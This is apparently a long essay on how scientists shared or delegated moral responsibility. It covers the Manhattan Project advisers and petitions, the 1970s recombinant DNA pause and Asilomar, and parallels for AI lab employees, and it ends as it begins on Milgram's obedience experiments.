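In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, set up a group of senior civilians called the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. A Scientific Panel of four physicists, all with senior posts in the project, advised the committee. Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, and Enrico Fermi was an associate director there. Arthur Compton ran the Chicago laboratory, and Ernest Lawrence led the work on separating uranium at Berkeley.

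On 1 June the committee favoured using the bomb as soon as possible on "a war plant surrounded by workers’ homes", according to minutes quoted in Kirstein's *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb* (2001). Compton briefed his Chicago staff the next day. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, the briefing prompted a burst of activity, including a report by seven scientists under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933. When Franck joined the project, he had obtained a promise that he could put his views to a senior policymaker if the United States was about to get the bomb before anyone else.

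In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued mostly from the long-term interests of the United States. They thought the bomb could not stay secret for more than a few years because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They argued that having more bombs than an enemy would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, so safety depended on an international agreement. But other countries would hardly trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it on a city. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought it might be better not to reveal the bomb yet, because revealing it would start an arms race by the next morning.

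The Franck Report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

They also explained why they were addressing the question. They claimed no authority on national policy, but they belonged to a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They wrote that earlier scientists could disclaim responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but "we cannot take the same attitude now". On this view, scientists had a duty to speak because of what they knew, even if they were not experts on Japan.

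According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton forwarded it with a covering note in which he objected that a delay would prolong the war and cause more deaths. Kirstein points out that Compton also misdescribed the report as opposing any use of the bomb in war. Franck's group had allowed that the government might use it after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved. Stimson's deputy on the committee made much the same error when he told Stimson about the report on 26 June. Historians are unsure whether Stimson ever read it.

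The public first saw the report in 1946, after military censors had made eight changes. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes deciphering a sentence in the archives that someone had crossed out and then typed over with x's. The sentence contained no technical secret. It expressed a fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not certain of the word "nascent".

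The Scientific Panel considered and rejected a demonstration of the bomb. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that their fellow scientists disagreed about the first use of the bomb. The panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

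These two statements are hard to reconcile. Physicists could say how bright an explosion over an empty island would look, but whether it would persuade Japan's government to surrender was a political question. In 1954 Oppenheimer testified that the panel "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan". Designing a convincing demonstration was partly a technical problem within the scientists' competence. Teams at Los Alamos spent years making the bomb more destructive, but according to *Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012), they made no technical effort to design such a demonstration.

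The panel's modesty did not reduce its influence. The Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June. The committee could then rely on the scientists' view that no alternative existed, while the scientists left the decision to bomb a city to the committee.

### Szilard's petition and Teller's refusal

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped start the American programme in 1939, tried to reach the president. In May 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who refused to pass it on. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes asked how the government could get money from Congress for atomic research if it had nothing to show for the money already spent.

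In July Szilard turned to a petition. The 3 July version asked the president not to use atomic bombs in that phase of the war, and 59 people in Chicago signed it, according to the Atomic Archive's notes on *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard and 69 others signed it, among them two future Nobel laureates, several biologists, research assistants and a technician.

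Szilard had sent the first version of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything. But he pointed out that many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government, even though protest would have been dangerous and probably useless. The scientists in America risked only their superiors' displeasure. He also thought that the public's ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because only they could form an opinion.

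Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist and a friend of Szilard's, received the petition at Los Alamos and declined to sign. His reply is dated 4 July in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (1945), though Wellerstein dates the copy in Oppenheimer's papers to 2 July. Teller admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, not out of duty, and that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. He thought using the bomb in combat might help convince people that the next war would be fatal. His main point was that happening to work out "this dreadful thing" should not give scientists "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". He wrote that this responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, which required lifting the secrecy.

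Teller was leaving the decision to a public that did not know there was a decision to make. He understood this, and expected the government to release the facts as soon as the military situation allowed. In practice, that meant after the bombing of Hiroshima, when it was too late for the public to decide whether to use the bomb there. Szilard also started from the public's ignorance, but concluded that those who knew about the bomb had to speak while they could still influence the decision.

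Teller later told the interviewer S. L. Sanger that he had meant to collect signatures at Los Alamos until Oppenheimer talked him out of it, saying scientists had no business meddling in politics. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that he was "ashamed" of having given in. In the letter, Teller gave only his own reasons, but he sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he thought it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least on the main points. Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice in favour of military use about two weeks earlier.

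In his 2001 memoirs, Teller wrote that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics. He thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to President Truman. Even scientists who doubted their own political judgement could usefully have done this, because it would have given those in charge another option while leaving the decision to them.

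The petition moved slowly through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued its order to use the bomb. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where officials filed it, and Truman never saw it. One official justified this by saying that scientists already had a voice through the Scientific Panel, although the panel had said it had no special competence in politics.

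At Oak Ridge, 18 scientists signed their own version of Szilard's petition, which asked for an explicit warning about a new weapon. The chemist George Parker organised a counter-petition there that accused Szilard of endangering security and claimed to speak for people with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. Staff who speak freely may therefore argue for a dangerous use of their work as well as against it.

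After the war, officials listed the Chicago signers and labelled each one "Important" or "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed many of these documents, suspects that officials wanted the lists for retaliation. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge, though he thinks the lists show that security officers were still watching the signers.

### What the Chicago poll measured

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, the director of the Chicago laboratory, to poll its scientists. They voted in July, before the first bomb test, and 150 of about 250 took part, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Each voter chose one of five options. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, gave Compton these figures:

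| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most effective for a prompt surrender with few American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
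| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The first three options add up to 87%, which could be used to show that the scientists supported the bombing, while the second, third and fourth add up to 83%, which could be used to show that they opposed a surprise attack. Both totals include the most popular choice, "a military demonstration in Japan", which could mean a bomb on an isolated naval base or a bomb on a city. Kirstein notes that officials often used "military demonstration" as a euphemism for bombing a full range of targets. Compton told Nichols that he preferred this option too, and he could see Hiroshima as consistent with it. Many of those who voted for it may have had something much milder in mind.

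Only 15% of those polled chose immediate use without conditions. But few wanted to rule out military use altogether, so Szilard's supporters could not claim to speak for everyone in the laboratory.

### Could the scientists rely on the people in charge?

A scientist who left the decision to Truman, Stimson and the Interim Committee was delegating to people who clearly had the task. Truman was commander-in-chief, and Stimson had created the committee to give advice on atomic policy. It is harder to assess whether they met the other conditions for delegation, which are having the facts, the ability to stop the work and enough independence to do so.

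Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb until he became president in April 1945. Stimson and Groves then gave him a long briefing, in which Stimson warned that atomic weapons might completely destroy modern civilisation. According to the historian Peter Kuznick, Truman later said he "felt the same fear". But the Nuclear Museum reports that nobody told him about the option of demonstrating the bomb. The Interim Committee discussed a demonstration for only a few minutes over lunch on 31 May.

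Secrecy also divided the knowledge needed to weigh the bomb's use. According to a U.S. Army history, only a handful of senior officials in Washington knew about the bomb, so the strategists planning the defeat of Japan did not take it into account. The scientists knew about the bomb but had little information about Japan. Groves also insisted on compartmentalisation, which meant telling each worker only what the job required. Many of the more than 100,000 people on the project did not know that they were making a bomb, and could hardly have weighed the consequences. Security officers at Oak Ridge stopped the petition because it implied that the project had a usable weapon.

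These limits excuse many people, but some more than others. A technician who watched dials at Oak Ridge had nothing to judge. Wilson knew what the bomb was for and, as a courier, regularly travelled to Chicago, where he heard scientists discuss a demonstration. He was free to mention those discussions at Los Alamos and did so. He did not know how close Japan was to surrender, but he could have recognized that he did not know.

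Truman had the authority to stop the bombing, but the plan did not require him to consider whether he should. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, writes that historians still dispute when Truman decided to use the bomb, and that the closest thing to a presidential directive is the Army's order of 25 July. In that order, the Army also told the Air Force to drop further bombs as they became available, so the attack on Nagasaki needed no new decision. Groves later described Truman's part as noninterference with existing plans. On 10 August, after the second bomb, Truman ordered that no third be dropped without his approval.

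The advisory process was weakest in its independence. Groves had spent about two billion dollars on the project and wanted to show that it had been worthwhile, and the scientists' objections had to pass through him. The members of the Scientific Panel were judging the use of something they had spent years building. Papers at the UC San Diego Library show that fifteen scientists wrote in June to propose adding the chemist Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes, to the panel. They asked for him as an expert on chemistry rather than as a critic, but his appointment would have added someone more sceptical of using the bomb.

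A scientist at Chicago could therefore reasonably leave the final decision to Truman, but had much less reason to assume that Truman would hear what the scientists thought. Franck and Szilard acted on this distinction by trying to inform the government without trying to make the decision themselves.

### Could more dissent have changed the outcome?

Historians disagree about how much the scientists differed from the government. Kirstein argues that writers have exaggerated the gap, since Franck and Szilard both described conditions under which the United States might use the bomb. In his view, even a petition that reached Truman would have proposed only a modest change in policy. That seems too dismissive, because publishing detailed surrender terms could have mattered a great deal if they had let Japan keep its emperor, though Szilard's petition did not mention him.

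In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1995), Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman's advisers knew of other ways to end the war and chose the bomb partly to impress the Soviet Union. If so, the scientists would have been telling the government something it already knew and had decided against. Barton Bernstein thinks that American leaders had long assumed they would use the bomb and saw no reason to look for ways to avoid it. On his account, dissent had a slightly better chance, since a good argument sometimes persuades people who have never examined an assumption. The chemist Lilli Hornig, who was at Los Alamos, liked the idea of a petition but felt that the military had made up its mind long before.

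The case of Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, is the best evidence against the power of dissent. On 27 June he recommended warning Japan two or three days before the bomb was used and offering to let it keep the emperor. He had the access that Franck and Szilard lacked, but his memo made no visible difference. However, Oswald Brewster, an engineer on the project, wrote a letter proposing to stop production of bomb material and demonstrate the weapon. Stimson was impressed enough to pass the letter to the Army's chief of staff, though he did not follow its advice.

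Wellerstein doubts that a demonstration would have worked, because even the destruction of Hiroshima did not by itself make Japan surrender at once. Some historians think the Soviet Union's declaration of war two days later mattered more, while others credit the bombs with giving Japan's emperor a reason to intervene.

Dissent might have had more effect earlier, if more scientists had refused to work. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos in 1944 made no difference to the schedule, but if several dozen key people had left with him, the bomb might not have been ready in August 1945. The war might then have ended without it, or gone on for months, with more firebombing and perhaps an invasion. Nobody can say which outcome was more likely, and the scientists could not have known at the time.

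### The speech and the hydrogen bomb

On 2 November 1945, shortly after resigning as director, Oppenheimer gave the Association of Los Alamos Scientists a speech that Los Alamos has published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed motives people had given for building the bomb, such as fear of Germany, curiosity and the hope of ending the war, but said that in the end they had done it because it was an "organic necessity". He said a scientist believes it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind as much power over it as possible, and so "cannot stop such a thing".

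This is close to Percy Bridgman's view that science must not be limited, and it is a poor account of what had happened. The Army had built factories, recruited thousands of people and set deadlines, and Rotblat had stopped working on the bomb. But later in the speech, Oppenheimer told his audience that they were "not only scientists" but also men, who depended morally on their fellow men, and he called atomic weapons a danger that everyone in the world shared. He wanted scientists to help bring about international control, but he did not explain why that responsibility should begin only when the bomb was finished.

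Four years later, after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The Commission was the civilian agency that had taken over from the Manhattan Project. In the committee's report of 30 October 1949, all eight members present advised against the effort. Glenn Seaborg, who had served on Franck's committee, was abroad, but had written that, with reluctance, he could not conclude that the country should hold back.

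They gave both practical and moral reasons. Nobody yet had a design that would work, and the effort would take reactor capacity away from making ordinary atomic bombs. Six members, including Oppenheimer, also wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it.

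In 1945 Fermi and Oppenheimer claimed no special competence in political problems. By 1949 they had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, and the hydrogen bomb would be so destructive that its uses were easier to judge. They also had a formal invitation to advise, and the commission passed the report to Truman. Three of the five commissioners agreed with it. On 31 January 1950, however, Truman ordered work to continue, and American scientists tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

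Advice had reached the person with the authority to decide, and he rejected it. Delegation ought to work this way, even if his decision was wrong. In *The Advisors* (1976), the weapons physicist Herbert York argued that the United States could have safely waited, because it would have had time to catch up if the Soviet Union had gone first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have pressed on regardless and taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

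After being overruled, each adviser had to decide whether to help with the hydrogen bomb. Fermi went back to Los Alamos and helped with the calculations. Oppenheimer dropped his objections in 1951, after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design that he called "technically sweet". He told a security hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something like that, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. The charges against him at that hearing included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, and he lost his security clearance. Wilson thought the deeper cause was Oppenheimer's quarrel with the Air Force over how to use atomic weapons. Either way, other government scientists could see that unwelcome advice, even when the government had asked for it, might later count against them.

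### A wartime project and a commercial lab

People in AI have themselves compared their work to the Manhattan Project. In a 2023 *New York Times* profile, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. The most important similarities are in how the scientists reasoned. They started because of a rival and continued after the rival was gone. They found the work absorbing, and the leaders who reassured them also had a deadline to meet.

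AI builders are in a very different position from the atomic scientists, however, and some of the differences make deference harder to justify. Voters could remove the president who oversaw the Manhattan Project, but they cannot remove a lab's chief executive. The country was also at war, so a delay could mean that more soldiers died, while a lab that delays a model usually loses revenue or its lead over competitors. The lab's delay may also postpone some medical or scientific benefit, but seldom one as immediate as ending a war.

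An AI builder is also freer to find things out and to speak. She can read her company's published safety tests, ask colleagues what they are working on, and resign without inventing a story about her family. Confidentiality agreements restrict what she can reveal, but she can argue in public for slowing down, as biologists did about their own research in 1974. Rotblat could have gone to prison for explaining too fully why he left. She therefore has less excuse than Rotblat for keeping quiet, and less excuse than the workers at Oak Ridge for not knowing what she is building.

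In another respect her position is harder. The Los Alamos scientists knew what the bomb was for, whereas a better training method is not tied to any one use, so she cannot settle the matter with one decision about one target. But because a lab releases one model after another, she can learn from the last release and raise a concern before the next, a chance the scientists of 1945 did not have before Hiroshima.

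Before she takes the job, she could also ask for a right to be heard, as Franck did. Franck was promised a hearing but reached only an aide in Washington, so she would do well to ask who will read her objections and by what date that person must reply.

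## Biologists and the pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. If they put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, the bacterium could copy the foreign genes every time it divided.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use recombinant DNA to study SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that is easy to grow and lives in the human gut. An altered strain might infect someone in the laboratory, carry tumour genes into the gut and spread to other people. Nobody knew whether this could happen. Millions of people had already received SV40 by accident in contaminated polio vaccine, and Fredrickson (1991) reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the available data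 showed no change in their cancer rates. But a bacterium that multiplied in the gut would expose people to the genes in a new way.

### From a telephone call to a public letter

Mertz described her plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist who taught the course, called Berg on 28 June to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), he also urged his students to give up part of the scientist's "right to follow his nose without regard to consequences".

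Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists, including Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford. He found he could not say for certain that his own staff were safe. By the end of the year he had postponed the experiment.

Mertz also had doubts. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how a course at MIT had made her uneasy about using genetic engineering for eugenics and weapons. She told Berg that she would not pursue her original project. In 1972 she discovered that a particular enzyme cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, which are easy to join. She used it to make molecules containing SV40 genes, and when someone at a meeting asked whether she had put them into *E. coli*, she said she had destroyed them in a steriliser. If she had put them into the bacteria, she might have been the first person to clone a gene.

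Her restraint did not stop anyone else, and her discovery made the work much easier. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the same enzyme to join DNA carrying resistance to two antibiotics and put it into *E. coli*. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then worked with them to put frog DNA into the bacterium, and Berg learned of it only afterwards. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some scientists who asked for materials were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

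Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted scientists to acknowledge the hazards of his viruses and agree to precautions before he shared them. The viruses combined SV40 with a virus that infects human airways. In August 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and director of Cold Spring Harbor, demanded samples and listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples a month later but kept pressing his superiors for precautions, which NIH eventually adopted for sharing these viruses.

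The wider field took up the question in June 1973, after Boyer described his results at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Soll, for time to discuss the hazards. The chairs set aside about half an hour on the last morning, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. In a letter to the academy's president, Singer and Soll (1973) warned of new viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". The participants also agreed to publish the letter, which made the warning public.

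The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, remarked that if they had any guts they would simply tell people to stop. In July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses. The paper asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but not to halt that work. It also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year.

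The eleven signers, who included Watson, Cohen and Boyer, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. Because they named the experiments, biologists could tell whether the request covered their own work. They could also hold back without assuming that a rival would publish first. Berg writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists universally observed the pause, although many disliked it.

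### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

The biologists knew very little about the risks, and each group of specialists feared that outsiders would restrict its work. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, helped them overcome these problems by promoting "biological containment", which meant weakening the bacteria and viruses so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This gave biologists a way to make experiments safer in addition to building more secure rooms. A group of scientists stayed up that night designing a safer virus for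 carrying genes.

On the third evening, lawyers described what might happen in court if someone fell ill. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg called for a vote on it just before lunch the next day. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

In the published version, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They proposed four levels:

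| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Examples of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are easy to assess and probably very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new types of organism, but probably not more harmful ones | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | May create an organism that could cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure to keep organisms in, weakened bacteria |
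| High | Could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

The biologists assigned most frog DNA to the low containment level and primate DNA to the moderate one, because they thought primate DNA was more likely to carry hidden viruses dangerous to people. They wanted a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins, to wait even if a laboratory had the best containment then available.

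NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. For EK2, a laboratory had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

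Unlike Mertz in 1971, a graduate student planning a similar experiment in 1977 could therefore look up the required containment without first working out whether a tumour gene might survive in someone's gut. NIH had taken on judging such risks, had the facts because the experimenters had supplied them, and could stop most of the work. The student could reasonably leave the judgment to NIH, but only because people who did the experiments had first noticed the danger and worked out how to limit it. An AI engineer whose method may add an ability that nobody has assessed is closer to Mertz's position than to the student's.

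Independence was NIH's weakest point as a regulator. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that an agency could not properly regulate research it also paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In 1978 the health secretary had lay members, including a lay chairman, added to the advisory committee. Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, had reservations but later supported the change.

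The organisers still expected researchers to use some judgement of their own under the rules. Berg and colleagues wrote that each investigator had to decide whether special circumstances called for stricter containment than they had suggested. The head of a laboratory also had to explain the hazards to staff before an experiment began. This supports the view that part of the judgement stays with the person doing the work, even under a good system.

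Rules also protect people only if researchers learn them. In early 1977 a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, working on the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that he mistakenly thought NIH had cleared. The laboratory discovered the error on 4 February but kept studying the altered bacteria before destroying them. Yi quotes an observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period and found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

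### Watson, Lederberg and the relaxation of the rules

Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he called for ending the pause without imposing detailed restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, and he later called the pause "a silly emotional response". Lederberg feared that the scientists' recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation", which would be hard to undo if they had overestimated the danger.

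Watson was right that sorting experiments into four levels without data involved guesswork, but the lack of data didn't show that the risks were small. The organisers conceded that their first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and proposed to start with strict rules and revise them as evidence came in. This approach also helped with the problem that some of the restricted experiments were the ones needed to find out whether the technique was dangerous.

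Lederberg's worry was reasonable too. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and Representative Richard Ottinger had proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the NIH guidelines. None became law, but if one had, scientists might have had to wait years for Congress to change it.

In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter reporting that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. Biologists had also learned that bacteria lack the machinery to use most natural genes from higher organisms. NIH eased its rules from January 1979, and a year later it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health.

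The people who had thought the technique safe were therefore right about the outcome, but in 1974 nobody had the evidence to show it. The pause did little harm, since it delayed a limited set of experiments for seven months. The guidelines were a greater burden. To clone insulin genes, a team led by Walter Gilbert of Harvard had to use a maximum-containment laboratory in Britain. By then Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech, which avoided the restrictions by building the human insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. Genentech produced insulin in bacteria in 1978, so scientists still reached the goal under the rules, though by a different method.

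### Who should have decided?

Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of recombinant DNA. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, the MIT biologist whose course had influenced Mertz. He wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, and they did not invite him. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking the scientists to continue the pause until the public could take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

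Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists that "this group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", which he called a social decision. Biologists were the best people to say whether a weakened bacterium would survive in a sewer, but they had no special authority to say how much risk their neighbours should bear for new knowledge. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended, so the public could not respond before the scientists voted.

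Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the Senate's health subcommittee, made the same complaint in a speech in 1975. He commended the scientists for thinking about the social consequences of their work, but objected that they had imposed and lifted the pause alone. He said they were making public policy in private. Kennedy later proposed a bill to create a national commission, with a majority of nonscientists, to license laboratories, but he withdrew his support when scientists opposed it.

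Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave ordinary citizens a say in whether recombinant DNA research should go ahead. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory there, and the mayor, Al Vellucci, warned of incurable diseases and monsters. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council held a hearing that lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates. On the board's advice, Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA. The law largely gave the NIH guidelines legal force.

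Many scientists had feared that laypeople would panic and ban the work. The Cambridge board did neither, even though the mayor had tried hard to frighten people. Its members had no research of their own to protect, so when they reached much the same conclusion as the experts, they gave the guidelines support that the Asilomar participants could not have provided themselves. The historian Robin Scheffler (2025) argues that public scrutiny also helped the industry by enabling commercial biotechnology to operate around Boston. He concludes that the communities involved asked broader questions than the scientists had asked in 1975.

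Critics have since argued that the narrow agenda did lasting damage. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study how societies govern science, objected to treating Asilomar as a model for decisions about gene editing. By defining the problem as an accidental escape from a laboratory, the scientists had decided which questions counted. When companies later planted genetically modified crops in open fields, people argued about ecology, farming and corporate power, and rules for containing bacteria were of little help. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar left its mark more through its approach to self-regulation, which others now hold up as a precedent, than through its specific rules.

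Berg replied that most of the omitted uses were still far in the future. The scientists had three days to address an urgent question about health, and they expected others to take up the remaining issues as they became pressing. He also thought they had earned the public's trust by warning about their own work before anyone else did.

This is a good answer about gene therapy, which doctors did not begin testing in an approved trial until 1990, but a weaker one about weapons. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The danger was not remote, though a session at Asilomar would probably not have prevented it. Trust was also harder to keep than to win, and Berg spent much of the next few years defending the research before city councils and Congress.

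In February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy convened 300 people from six continents at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. This time the programme included biological weapons. Assessments published around the anniversary still differed. Baltimore told Distillations that things "would have been a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted. Campos admired how the scientists had made room for disagreement while the science was unsettled, and saw a similar uncertainty around AI. Yi wrote that the pause had failed to address the commercial motives that were already emerging.

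### Why restraint was easier than it would be in AI

Berg could bring much of his field's leadership together in one chapel. Most of the American researchers depended on grants from the same public agency, so the agency could use those grants to enforce a common rule. Frontier AI labs are also few, but they get their money from investors and customers, and no single funder could make them all stop.

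The biologists could describe the worrying experiments in advance by naming the kinds of genes and organisms involved. A short list of AI work to defer would be harder to write, because a general improvement in training has no comparable ingredient to name.

Money was a factor in 1974, though a smaller one than it is in AI. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, during the pause both men had asked for. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Most of the field did not hear of it until after Asilomar. Stanford's lawyers said that neither inventor would profit personally, but participants judging one another's advice had good reason to want to know about the application. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, and its shares doubled in value immediately after going on sale in 1980.

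The biologists acted just before large fortunes came to depend on their work. Berg doubted that the same approach would succeed on questions "beset with economic self-interest". Large fortunes have long depended on the work of AI companies, which helps to explain why the AI employees who signed a public letter in July 2026 sought help from government.

One successful case is enough to disprove Oppenheimer's claim that scientists cannot stop. In 1974 biologists in many countries put off promising experiments because of a danger that nobody had demonstrated. It cannot show how often such efforts work, and people remember this case partly because it succeeded. It is also weak evidence of what scientists would do if a danger turned out to be real. The biologists gave up a few experiments for seven months and expected to resume most of them. Nobody knows whether they would have held back for years,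 delaying their careers and a new industry, if the first tests had shown that altered bacteria could spread cancer.

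## Experiments on delegation and shared blame

Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people's conduct changes when someone else takes over a decision or shares the blame for it. In a laboratory, they can change one feature of a situation, such as who presses a switch, and compare how people behave. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, so we can't test whether more of the physicists would have objected in 1945 under a different chain of command.

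### Milgram's side task

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran the best-known of these experiments between August 1961 and May 1962. A volunteer playing the "teacher" read word pairs to a "learner" in another room and punished each mistake with an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in steps to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the volunteer heard him grunt, then demand to be released at 150 volts, and later scream. Whenever the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 people went to 450 volts.

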